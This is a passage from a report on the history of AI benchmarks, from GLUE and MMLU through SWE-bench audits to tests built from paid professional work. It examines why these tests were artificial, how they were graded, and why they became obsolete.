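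Five months later, the best published system had reached 77.8% on SQuAD, according to *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test. The system had closed about three quarters of the gap to the human score, or about two thirds using the higher human score of 90.5% given in *NewsQA*. The same paper describes SQuAD as more realistic than the other large reading tests of the time, which shows how low the standard of realism was.

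Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine existing tasks into a single score in *GLUE* because, they argued, language technology must work across tasks, genres and data sets to be as useful as possible. They included tasks with little training data to favour models that carry knowledge from one task to another.

The individual GLUE tasks still didn't resemble anyone's work. In one, a system reads that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer, and has to decide whether it follows that Christopher Reeve had an accident. The correct answer is no, because the text doesn't mention an accident, although he did have one.

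An early system scored 66.5 on GLUE. BERT, a pretrained model from Google, reached 80.2, and by early July 2019 the best score was 88.4, above the estimated human score of 87.1. Largely the same group then produced a harder version, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). They invited proposals from other researchers, received about 30, and ended up with eight tasks, including two from GLUE. In one task, a system reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and chooses whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that someone had cut the grass.

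Several of the group's rules made realistic tasks unlikely. Most college-educated English speakers had to be able to do each task, so the group excluded material that requires specialist knowledge, such as medical notes and scientific papers. A program had to be able to score the answers in agreement with human judgement, which ruled out some writing tasks. Each task needed public training data and a licence that allowed reuse. The group also preferred simple formats, to discourage competitors from building a special system for each task.

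None of these rules protected weak systems from failure. Wang and colleagues required tasks beyond the best systems of the day and rejected proposed tasks on which BERT already scored too well. The tasks they chose still easily avoided a floor effect, since BERT with some extra training scored 71.5, compared with 89.8 for people. A task built from medical notes might have given an equally useful spread of scores, but measuring human performance on it would have required doctors.

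### MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which moved from everyday reading to specialist knowledge. Its 15,908 multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for medical licensing exams. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a warning sign and drives up to a hermit's house, where a buried explosive injures him. The system has to choose the best answer about whether he can recover damages.

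Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues built MMLU to find out how much models had learned in pretraining. They knew that some researchers wanted models to write their own answers, but they chose multiple choice because generated text is notoriously hard to evaluate and has no standard measure. This made the test cheap to run but left out much of what professionals do. In one law question, a salesman ignores a warning sign on a hermit's property and is injured by an explosive buried in the driveway. In practice, the salesman's lawyer would have to establish what the sign said and whether the hermit had any money.

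A model could also state facts about a subject without being able to apply them. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, could recite the order of operations but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. It scored 43.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25% and untrained people got 34.5%. When MMLU was released, the best model was UnifiedQA, with 48.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%.

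"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, also suggested a more realistic test made of paid jobs from Mechanical Turk, the online market whose workers had labelled ImageNet. Many of these jobs involve images, which GPT-3 could not process, so the paper proposed the test for future models that could.

The table compares the six tests. The last column classifies the designers' stated reasons for their tasks as capability, comparison of methods (including diagnosing failures), or cost.

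| Test | Sample item | Stated purpose | Best early score | Approach to human level | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas (about 2010) | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large. What is too large? | Replace the Turing Test | 58% in 2016 (people about 95%) | 90.1% after about nine years | Cost (easy grading) |
| bAbI (2015) | John is in the playground. John picked up the football. Where is the football? | Find out which skills systems lack | 93% with hints, 49% without (people can reach 100%) | 16 of 20 tasks passed at launch, with hints | Methods; cost; some capability |
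| SQuAD (2016) | Who created Barq's? (illustration) | Provide a challenge in reading | 51.0% (people 86.8%) | 77.8% after five months | Methods |
| GLUE (2018) | Does it follow from Dana Reeve's death that Christopher Reeve had an accident? | Encourage general language systems | 66.5 (people 87.1) | Passed within 15 months | Methods |
| SuperGLUE (2019) | Why did my body cast a shadow: sunrise or cut grass? | Replace GLUE with a harder test | 71.5 (people 89.8) | Matched in about a year | Methods; cost |
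| MMLU (2020) | How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100? | Measure knowledge from pretraining | 48.9% (experts about 89.8%) | 67.6% after 18 months | Cost; some capability |

The Winograd schemas were mainly meant to be a fair test of intelligence. That aim fits none of the three labels, though it is clearly a priority other than usefulness. The bAbI entry includes capability because the designers believed that many learning systems could not yet do even these simple tasks, and that failures on harder tasks would be difficult to interpret.

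### What researchers expected

The Epoch AI essay suggests that researchers built simple, cheap tests because they underestimated how fast AI would progress. Statements from the time support the idea that they underestimated progress. In 2019 Wang and colleagues expected the gaps between BERT and people on SuperGLUE to be "challenging to close". The best score on GLUE's version of the Winograd schemas had just risen to 90.4% in a few months, after a long period without progress, but they still thought the last six points or so would be relatively difficult. About a year after SuperGLUE's release, Hendrycks and colleagues described performance on it as essentially human-level.

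Hendrycks and colleagues were unsure whether larger models alone would solve MMLU. They estimated that a model ten times the size would need about five times as much training text, and little text exists on esoteric subjects. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, one of the test's designers, published an expert forecast of 63.4% for June 2023. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, had already reached 67.6% by March 2022. Measured from the best score at MMLU's launch, the forecast implied a gain of about 0.4 percentage points a month, and the actual gain was about 1.0. Chinchilla also beat Gopher, an earlier and much larger model, by 7.6 points, so size alone did not produce the improvement.

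Kocijan and colleagues recall that Winograd schemas had seemed far beyond the technology of the time, but not everyone thought so. In 2011 Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Leora Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve them. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance. Also in 2011, Douglas Hofstadter, the author and cognitive scientist, warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without making progress on understanding.

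Hofstadter had warned against a different error, expecting too much from a high score. The designers had believed that a system able to solve the schemas would know much else. Later researchers found that simple word associations gave away the answer in 37 of 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, which points to the roof because people repair roofs more often than trees. Even when models chose the right answer, they often could not pick the right explanation for it. Designers could therefore underestimate future scores and still read too much into them.

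Underestimating progress explains why a test became obsolete quickly, but not why its tasks were artificial. If SuperGLUE's designers had foreseen how fast scores would rise, they would presumably have looked for harder tasks, but those could have been just as remote from anyone's work. Supporting the second half of the essay's claim would require evidence that designers considered a useful task and rejected it because they expected systems to fail. Among the reasons given for bAbI, SuperGLUE and MMLU, the postponed Mechanical Turk test comes closest. Low expectations may also have influenced which tasks designers thought of, but their published reasons would not show this.

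Researchers in 2020 were often right to expect little of language models in professional work, though they may have been wrong about how long that would remain true. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to improve a smaller model's performance on MMLU's professional law questions, where guessing would score 25%. Training it on about 2,000 more legal questions gave a score of 32.8%. Training it first on about 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised the score only to 36.1%. A model that struggled to choose between four prepared answers could hardly have advised a client.

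### Criticism in 2020 and 2021

De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning argued in 2020 that research on language interfaces lacked ecological validity, and they proposed a procedure that starts with the people who would benefit from such an interface. The tests in the table start instead from sources such as a simulated playground or a website of exam questions. Kocijan and colleagues similarly object to rival tests on the grounds that people do not ordinarily set out to label one sentence as following from another, or to mark the segment of a text that answers a question. They considered resolving pronouns more natural because readers do it constantly without noticing. A test can reflect how people read in this way without being useful to anyone.

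The same year, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues argued that researchers should define comprehension before testing it. A SuperGLUE item shows what can go wrong without a definition. Susan invites five friends to her birthday party, one of them is ill, and all five turn up. The system has to judge possible answers to the question of whether the sick friend recovered. The question is reasonable, but one of the main reasons for including the task was that it was difficult for the systems of the time. A designer who began with a definition might first have listed what any reader should know after the story, such as who came, the order of events and why Susan was sad, and then tested all of it, including the easy parts.

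Burnham gives a harsher account in Epoch AI's 2026 podcast, saying that around 2019 "it really wasn't clear that benchmarks correlated with anything". He thinks test designers often picked a random task that AI systems could not do, so he could learn only about that niche from a system's success. He was a critic at the time, which may colour his memory. He is kinder to the Winograd schemas, which somebody had put on a list of five signs that artificial general intelligence had arrived. He thinks such lists have not been far off, and that high scores on the schemas reflected a new and valuable fluency with language, even though the world did not change immediately. His colleague Adamczewski replies that if AI had stopped improving at that point, its effects would have been small.

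In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Deborah Raji and colleagues objected that the designers of GLUE and SuperGLUE presented these benchmarks as general-purpose evaluations, which implied that success on their tasks was progress towards understanding language as a whole. Other researchers came to treat GLUE scores as a general marker of progress. SuperGLUE's overall score illustrates the problem. Wang and colleagues had no fair basis for weighting its eight tasks, so they weighted them equally. A gain of eight points on pronouns therefore raises the overall score by one point, as does the same gain on questions from web users, though few users would value the two equally.

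Designers of artificial tests can reasonably answer some of this criticism by saying that isolated skills are easier to diagnose. Weston and colleagues could repair their system's handling of yes/no questions because the task contained almost nothing else. Epoch AI argued similarly in 2026 for keeping tests of reasoning alongside realistic ones, because failure on a long practical task doesn't show why the system failed. Failing an isolated test is more informative than passing it. A system that can't work out where John left the football will probably fail at real tasks that require the same reasoning, but Weston and colleagues did not claim that a system that answers correctly is close to understanding ordinary text. Being useful for diagnosis also doesn't make a collection of isolated skill tests a measure of general understanding.

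### Translation and search

Large numbers of people used web search and automatic translation every day in these years, and researchers in both fields tested systems on ordinary documents and queries. Systems could therefore handle some realistic language tasks, so limited capability can explain the use of unrealistic tests only for other kinds of language work.

The grading rules for SuperGLUE help explain why a general test might leave out translation. The usual automatic score for a translation, BLEU, counts how many short sequences of words it shares with a human translation. A good translation that uses different words can score badly, and Wang and colleagues cited problems with BLEU and similar scores when they excluded some tasks that involve writing. Translation specialists could accept an imperfect score or pay human judges because they wanted to improve translation. Designers of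 a general test had many other tasks to choose from, and translation was awkward to grade.

Systems tested on SuperGLUE came much closer to human performance on real people's questions than on puzzles that researchers had written. One of its eight tasks, BoolQ, consists of yes/no questions that people had typed into Google for their own purposes, such as "is barq's root beer a pepsi product". The best system at launch answered 80.4% correctly, compared with 89.0% for people and 62.3% for a program that always gave the more common answer. On the Winograd schemas, which were among the researchers' puzzles, BERT scored 64.3%, slightly less than a program that always gave the more common answer would have scored, while people scored 100%.

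BoolQ was still simpler than search, because somebody had already found a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer and the system only had to say yes or no. But it shows that designers in 2019 could get realistic questions that were manageably difficult and could be scored automatically. They gave these questions the same weight as the pronoun puzzles because they wanted to compare general methods, and because a search engine can often satisfy its users by matching words, without the understanding they wanted to measure.

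## Programming tests from HumanEval to SWE-bench and its successors, 2021 to 2026

Tests of programming became realistic sooner than tests of most other paid work. In 2021 the best-known programming test consisted of short exercises. By the end of 2023, researchers were testing language models on real bug reports from software that people used. The models improved greatly over the same few years, so the exact order of events is a good way to check the capability explanation.

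### HumanEval

OpenAI's Codex was a language model trained further on code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports how it did on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function (a named piece of program that takes an input and returns a result) and a short description, and the model has to write the rest. One problem is to add up the odd numbers in even positions in a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, which puts 5 and 7 in even positions. A program then runs the model's function on tests the model has not seen, an average of about eight per problem, and accepts it only if it passes them all.

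Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex solved 70.2% of them at least once. Repeated attempts reduce the floor effect because they can reveal a small chance of success. On one of the harder problems, undoing a simple cipher, each attempt had about a 0.5% chance of passing, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts was about 39%. The single-attempt score is closer to what a customer would get, since someone who wants a new function rarely has tests ready to pick out a correct version.

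Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand because Codex had learned from a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to problems from many sources. They knew of more than ten public collections of answers for one programming competition site alone. They ran the model's code against tests, rather than comparing its text with a reference answer, because two correct programs can look very different. When they tried BLEU, a score used for translation, wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. They also pointed out that programmers rely on tests to decide whether to accept new code. The grading was therefore fairly realistic even though the problems were exercises.

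GitHub Copilot, a commercial tool that suggests code as a programmer types, already ran on a version of Codex. Writing a function from its description resembles part of what Copilot did, so HumanEval was closer to real use than most language tests of the time, though it left out the rest of the program, the users and the bugs. Harder, more realistic problems would probably have been difficult to use because Codex would have failed them, but Chen and colleagues did not say they had rejected such problems for this reason. APPS, another test from 2021, asked for whole programs, and so few passed all their tests that the APPS paper also reported the share of individual tests passed.

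### SWE-bench

Two years later, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gave models a much more realistic task. A model receives an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request, and the project's entire code base as it stood at the time. It must change the code to resolve the issue.

One SWE-bench problem comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. A user had combined several mathematical models and used Astropy to check which outputs depended on which inputs. The answer was right for a simple combination but wrong when one combination was nested inside another. The user reported the correct and incorrect results and said this looked like a bug, but did not identify the cause. Astropy's developers fixed it by changing one value in one line. Most of the difficulty is in finding that line, since the average code base in SWE-bench has about 438,000 lines in 3,000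 files.

| | HumanEval (2021) | SWE-bench (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 164 | 2,294 |
| Source | Written by hand for the test | Issues from 12 open-source Python projects |
| What the model receives | The first line of a function and a description | An issue of about 195 words and a whole code base |
| What it has to produce | One function | Changes to existing code (33 lines in the average human repair) |
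| Grading | About 8 tests per problem | The project's own tests |
| Launch scores | Codex 28.8%, GPT-3 0% | Claude 2 1.96%, GPT-3.5 0.17% |

Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, had the best score when SWE-bench launched in October 2023. The test was hard partly because no model could read a whole code base at once, so a keyword search first selected some files for it. At one common setting, the search missed every file that needed changing in almost half of the cases. Even when the researchers gave Claude 2 exactly the files that needed changing, it solved only 4.8% of the problems.

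Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench in 2023, when AI systems could not yet do the work it tested. If capability alone explained which tests were published, nobody would have published it that early. They gave two reasons for doing so: models had saturated the existing tests, and companies were already selling coding assistants. They wanted a test that reflected real uses and would help shape future models. They also worked at universities, while the simpler HumanEval came from a company with a product to sell, which is the opposite of what one would expect if companies with customers were the main source of realism.

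The low scores on SWE-bench led its team to compromise. They thought the benchmark would be useful for measuring long-term progress but might intimidate people who wanted to make progress soon, so they also released SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 problems that were more self-contained and cheaper to run. In this case the floor effect directly reduced realism, although the easier subset didn't help much, since Claude 2 solved only 3.0% of it.

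The full test was large enough to separate systems even when their scores were near zero. Claude 2 solved about 45 problems, and the larger version of SWE-Llama, which Jimenez and colleagues had trained, solved about 16. The gap is only 1.3 percentage points, but it amounts to about 3.7 standard errors by the formula used earlier for the floor effect. With the same success rates and only 300 problems, it would have been about 1.3 standard errors. Researchers can therefore use a realistic test on weak systems if they can get thousands of tasks cheaply.

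### Free tests

Open-source projects had already produced most of the material for SWE-bench. Users had reported problems, and developers had fixed them and written tests to check the fixes. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and filtered them almost entirely with programs. They kept the ones that developers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that added or changed tests. They then ran the tests on the code before and after each change, and kept a problem only if at least one test went from failing to passing.

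At the conference speaker's estimate of $15,000 a task, writing 2,294 tasks from scratch would have cost about $34 million, though that estimate is probably too high for most bug repairs. Hardly any other profession produces so much public work with automatic checks attached, so the fact that programming tests became realistic early supports the cost explanation.

Researchers probably needed some reason to think that systems would improve at a benchmark like SWE-bench before they would build one. The availability of tests does not explain why SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and not ten years earlier, because GitHub opened in 2008 and many of its projects had bug reports and tests long before anyone used them to evaluate language models. In 2013, every system would presumably have scored zero, and few people would have expected that to change soon. By 2023, models could write short functions, and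 a few could read long documents, though researchers did not need systems that could already do the task. A capability explanation therefore fits the dates better if it is based on what researchers expected rather than on what systems could do.

### The Verified subset

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench problems that human reviewers had checked to weed out those that were impossible to solve as written. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, its main model at the time, solved 33.2% of them. Part of the rise from Claude 2's 1.96% ten months earlier came from fairer problems and better software for helping a model search through a code base, rather than from better models.

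Scores on SWE-bench then rose from near zero to near the maximum in less than three years. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led one public leaderboard in June 2026 with 95.0%, and that an independent evaluator got the same result. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 describes performance as close to 100%. HumanEval had already lost most of its value. Scale Labs' *Coding* describes that test as less useful because several models score above 85%. SWE-bench was more realistic, but this did little to keep it from becoming obsolete.

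### The OpenAI audits

OpenAI stopped using the Verified subset in February 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems or their solutions in training. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests. Some tests rejected correct solutions that differed from the original in details such as a function's name. Others checked for behaviour that the issue had never requested.

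These faults arise partly because the tests were written for another purpose. A developer who fixes a bug writes tests for that particular fix and can assume that everyone on the project knows the intended behaviour, but a benchmark's tests must accept any good fix by someone who has read only the issue. The existing tests were therefore less suitable than they first seemed, and correcting them took the kind of human labour that SWE-bench had been designed to avoid.

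The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that models tended to fail, where faults are likely to be common. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the whole subset. But the faulty tests also make high scores suspicious. A model that scores 95.0% fails only 25 problems, so it must pass at least 57 of the 82 with faulty tests. It might do this by making the same choices as the original developers, which good programmers often do, or by having memorized their solution.

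Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand to avoid contamination. Jimenez and colleagues took their problems from GitHub and planned to guard against contamination by adding new issues. They also compared scores on issues from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models. However, the Verified subset stayed fixed while companies continued to train new models on public code. Real tasks with public solutions are easy to collect, but they become less trustworthy as tests with each new generation of models, which may have been trained on the solutions.

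OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, had built it from larger projects. Many of these have licences that restrict reuse, which gives AI companies a reason to leave the code out of their training data. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI had reviewed the tasks using human annotators and AI agents under human supervision. It has an interest in finding fault with problems that its own models fail, but it had created the Verified subset and had little to gain from discrediting it.

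Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should publish a coding leaderboard without a record of such checks. He wants it to include audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI launched its own programme of benchmark quality reviews in October 2026. Such audits add to the cost of a realistic test even when the tasks are free.

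### Passing tests and doing the job

A test suite can also accept bad work. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes an experiment at Northwestern University with 112 real security bugs. Many benchmarks for vulnerability patching check only whether the input that used to crash a program still does. The newest Claude model tested prevented the crash about 90% of the time, but passed the project developers' own tests for the repair only about 61% of the time. One bad repair to the programming language PHP reports an error whenever the input looks unusual, which prevents the crash but also breaks requests that PHP is supposed to handle. The researchers consider repairs that leave the flaw in place "strictly worse than no fix at all", because people will think the problem is solved.

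Even a project's own tests do not cover everything its developers care about. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but METR considered none of it ready to merge into the projects. Common faults were missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy code. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes on average to finish each piece of passing work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. By this estimate, the model's work was useful but unfinished, which a pass-or-fail score cannot show.

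A larger METR comparison in March 2026 used SWE-bench itself. Maintainers of some of the benchmark's projects reviewed AI fixes that had passed the automatic tests, and METR concluded that they would have rejected about half. This may exaggerate how far the models were from acceptable work, because they could not revise their fixes in response to the reviewers' comments, as a human contributor would. Even so, a SWE-bench score was a poor estimate of how many bug reports a project could hand over to a model without further effort.

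A program can measure some of what tests miss. Snorkel AI publishes results from a benchmark that scores models on whether their code works and on how bloated and wordy it becomes. In a recent version of the results table, the leading systems fully solved only about 14% to 16% of the benchmark's stages.

In 2025 METR also rated its own tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as mistakes that can't be undone and an environment that changes while the system is working. The average task had about three, and none had more than eight. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their results improved about as quickly on the messier half as on the tidier half. This fits the suggestion, described earlier, that messiness reduces what a system can do by a roughly constant factor. The evidence doesn't extend to the messiest work, because METR's tasks didn't include any.

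### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, avoids disputes about hidden requirements by specifying the task exactly. A model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It receives the program's documentation, some sample tests and a working copy that it can run on any input. The new version has to produce exactly the same output as the original. Epoch AI keeps about a third of the tests hidden, so a model cannot succeed by storing a list of the right answers. A model solves a task only if its program passes every test, of which there are hundreds or thousands per task.

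MirrorCode's 25 programs include small utilities, tools for biologists and interpreters for programming languages. Larger programs are harder, but the instructions and grading stay the same. On Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski, one of the benchmark's developers, says the largest programs have roughly 100,000 lines and the same design could in principle extend to software with tens of millions of lines.

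Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks, though this is a guess, as Adamczewski acknowledges about such estimates in general. At the salary assumed in the $15,000 estimate, $251 would pay for about one hour of the engineer's time. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests but failed one unusual case involving dates, so they did not count as solutions under the strict rule.

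When Epoch AI released the full results in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model failed on the most complex programs. One attempt at a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, whereas many programming benchmarks allow $1 to $10 per task. Contamination remains possible because the original programs are public. But models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they apparently had, so Epoch AI doubts that memorisation explains most of the results.

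Adamczewski had expected MirrorCode to be very hard, but models could do many of the early tasks before its release. Like the designers of SuperGLUE, he had underestimated how quickly systems would improve. His underestimate did not lead him to choose simple tasks, because he could make the test harder by adding larger programs.

MirrorCode is realistic in the size of its tasks but artificial in other respects. Few people need an exact copy of a program they already have, and customers can rarely say exactly what a new program should do. Epoch AI points out that a precise specification also makes it easier for a system to keep improving its work. Adamczewski wants to find out whether AI can do anything in software engineering if told precisely what to do. The models of 2026 could do plenty of less artificial programming work, so their weakness cannot explain the choice of an artificial task.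 MirrorCode's developers wanted to isolate one ability and grade it automatically, reasons much like those behind bAbI.

Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* takes nearly the opposite approach. Professional engineers write questions about large code bases and deliberately leave out some details, as people often do when they ask a coding assistant for help. One question is what sequence of connection attempts a mail server called maddy makes when the destination does not respond. To answer it, the model has to set up the software, run it and trace what happens. The best models meet all the grading criteria on only about 30% of the questions. Scale Labs reports that the best scores are below 45% on a companion set in which models write tests for existing software. These results suggest that a short task can still be difficult for a model when the instructions are vague, though they are not directly comparable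 with MirrorCode's.

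## Tests built from paid professional work, 2025 and 2026

Outside programming, paid work seldom comes with ready-made automatic tests, so AI benchmarks based on it need another way to grade results. Three such benchmarks came out between autumn 2025 and January 2026: GDPval from OpenAI, the Remote Labor Index from the Center for AI Safety (a research non-profit) and Scale AI, and APEX-Agents from Mercor, which runs a marketplace for professional experts. AI systems could by then do a good deal of professional work, so weak systems are a less likely explanation for whatever is still artificial in these benchmarks.

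### GDPval

To build *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they picked the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on work they had done. OpenAI has published 220 of these tasks.

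In one GDPval task, the system plays an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer preparing a quote for a prospective client. It receives the client's request and a price spreadsheet, looks up the World Health Organization standards that the quote must meet, and returns a spreadsheet. The average GDPval task takes a professional seven hours.

Experts from the same occupation compare a human's work with a model's, without labels, and say which is better or that they are equally good. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues sampled each model three times on each of the 220 tasks and had three people grade each sample, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work. The graders could sometimes guess which work was the model's, since OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.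 The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

When GDPval launched, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as the human's or better. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham's comparison of the three tests for Epoch AI, gives 74% as the best score by February 2026, for GPT-5.2 Pro. Progress since then is harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs an adaptation of GDPval that gives models relative ratings. In September 2026 it placed GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual scale for such ratings, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra also took about half as many steps per task, so its rating may be lower simply because it did less work.

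### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished work instead of commissioning new tasks. They advertised on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and paid an average of $41 per project. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and what the freelancer delivered. A minority of the 240 projects came from elsewhere, mostly from people whose work the researchers had found online. The average project took 28.9 hours, although half took 11.5 hours or less.

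In one project, the client wants a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations that show off their features. The system receives photographs of the earbuds from several angles. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it.

Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as good as the freelancer's version. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Judging took 11 minutes on average, and the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This agreement is weak evidence that the judging was reliable, because nearly everything failed, and two judges who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time.

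The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were fairly cheap, worth $1,720 in total out of a possible $143,991. This is a floor effect, and Manus completed only one more project than each of the next two systems. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked judges which of two AI attempts came closer to meeting the brief. Like the distances in DARPA's desert race, these comparisons measured partial success, and newer models generally ranked above older ones.

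About eight months later, the best score had risen to about 16%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, while The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5. Part of the gain came from better software around the models. Brand and Burnham report that the first evaluations allowed only an hour per project and supplied little of the software the work required. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even with more time and better tools, so the models themselves must have improved a good deal too.

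### APEX-Agents

Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) built *APEX-Agents* by having professionals act out whole projects. Teams of investment bankers, management consultants or corporate lawyers took roles such as partner and associate and spent five to ten days working for a client, played by another expert. Their emails, drafts and spreadsheets became 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that a system could do using those files.

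In one legal task, the system has to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The relevant files are mixed in with papers about an unrelated client and privacy laws from outside Europe. Other experts tried a fifth of the tasks and averaged 1.4 hours per task. Most tasks end in a short written message, and only 58 of the 480 require the system to create or edit a file.

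For each task, an expert lists the facts that an acceptable answer must contain, about four on average, and a language model checks the answer for each one. The answer passes only if it contains all of them. The model used for grading, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 such checks. It also had the highest score on the test at launch, 24.0%, which raises the concern that it may have favored its own answers. Vidgen and colleagues found that it wrongly gave itself credit in one of 84 checks, about the same rate as for other models, though that is a small sample.

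Gemini 3 Flash was also inconsistent. In eight attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 36.7% of tasks but every time on only 13.4%. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the best single-attempt score to 30%.

These scores probably understate what the models could do in an ordinary office. The experts tested draft tasks on leading models and then made them harder, so the final set may be more difficult than typical work. The models also had to learn dozens of awkward special-purpose tools. Brand and Burnham suspected that models would do better writing their own commands, and in *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), both models tested on the 480 tasks did score higher with a plain command line than with the special tools alone.

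| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects | 480 in banking, consulting and law |
| Origin | Experts wrote them from past work | Mostly jobs that clients had paid for | Experts wrote them after acting out projects |
| Information supplied | What the task needs | What the task needs | What the task needs, among many irrelevant files |
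| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 1 to 2 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare with human work | Three people compare with human work | Language model checks a list of facts |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% | 24.0% |
| Later best score | 74% (February 2026) | About 16% (mid-2026) | 30% (February 2026) |

### What the three tests simplify

Brand and Burnham consider the Remote Labor Index the most realistic of the three in its choice of tasks, because most began as real orders. APEX-Agents has the messiest work environment. GDPval covers by far the widest range of occupations, but its tasks are self-contained and free of clutter. The account manager's task, for example, leaves out finding the current price list, learning how large a discount she may offer, and getting approval for it.

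Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are self-contained. They excluded tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or communication between people, and they note that working out what a task involves is often part of the job. When they gave models less context, performance fell. The projects in the Remote Labor Index are equally self-contained, but Brand and Burnham think this is more realistic for freelance work, because a freelancer seldom knows much about the client's business.

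In all three tests, the system receives one set of instructions and hands in one result, with no chance to ask questions or respond to feedback. APEX-Agents tells systems that they cannot ask for clarification. Its designers knew roughly how much of the job they were leaving out, because they had surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who said they spent about 28% of their working time on meetings and communication and 47% on their core activities.

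Some realistic tasks also become less realistic with age. One GDPval task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, as if that period were still to come. A system with web access can now look up what happened. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the tasks have this problem.

### Organisational difficulty

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "organisational task difficulty" for difficulty that comes from the people and rules around a task rather than from the task itself. In its example, a human resources employee has to work out the official start date of some staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the information is spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees. Some of these sources contradict each other, and some are confidential. The café owner's lawyer faces the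 same kind of difficulty when she has to find out about a phone call that isn't in the folder.

Barres and colleagues looked for six conditions that create this difficulty:

- work that depends on other people's work
- dispersed or contradictory information
- divided authority
- constraints on timing and order
- conflicting interests or personal consequences
- circumstances that change during the task

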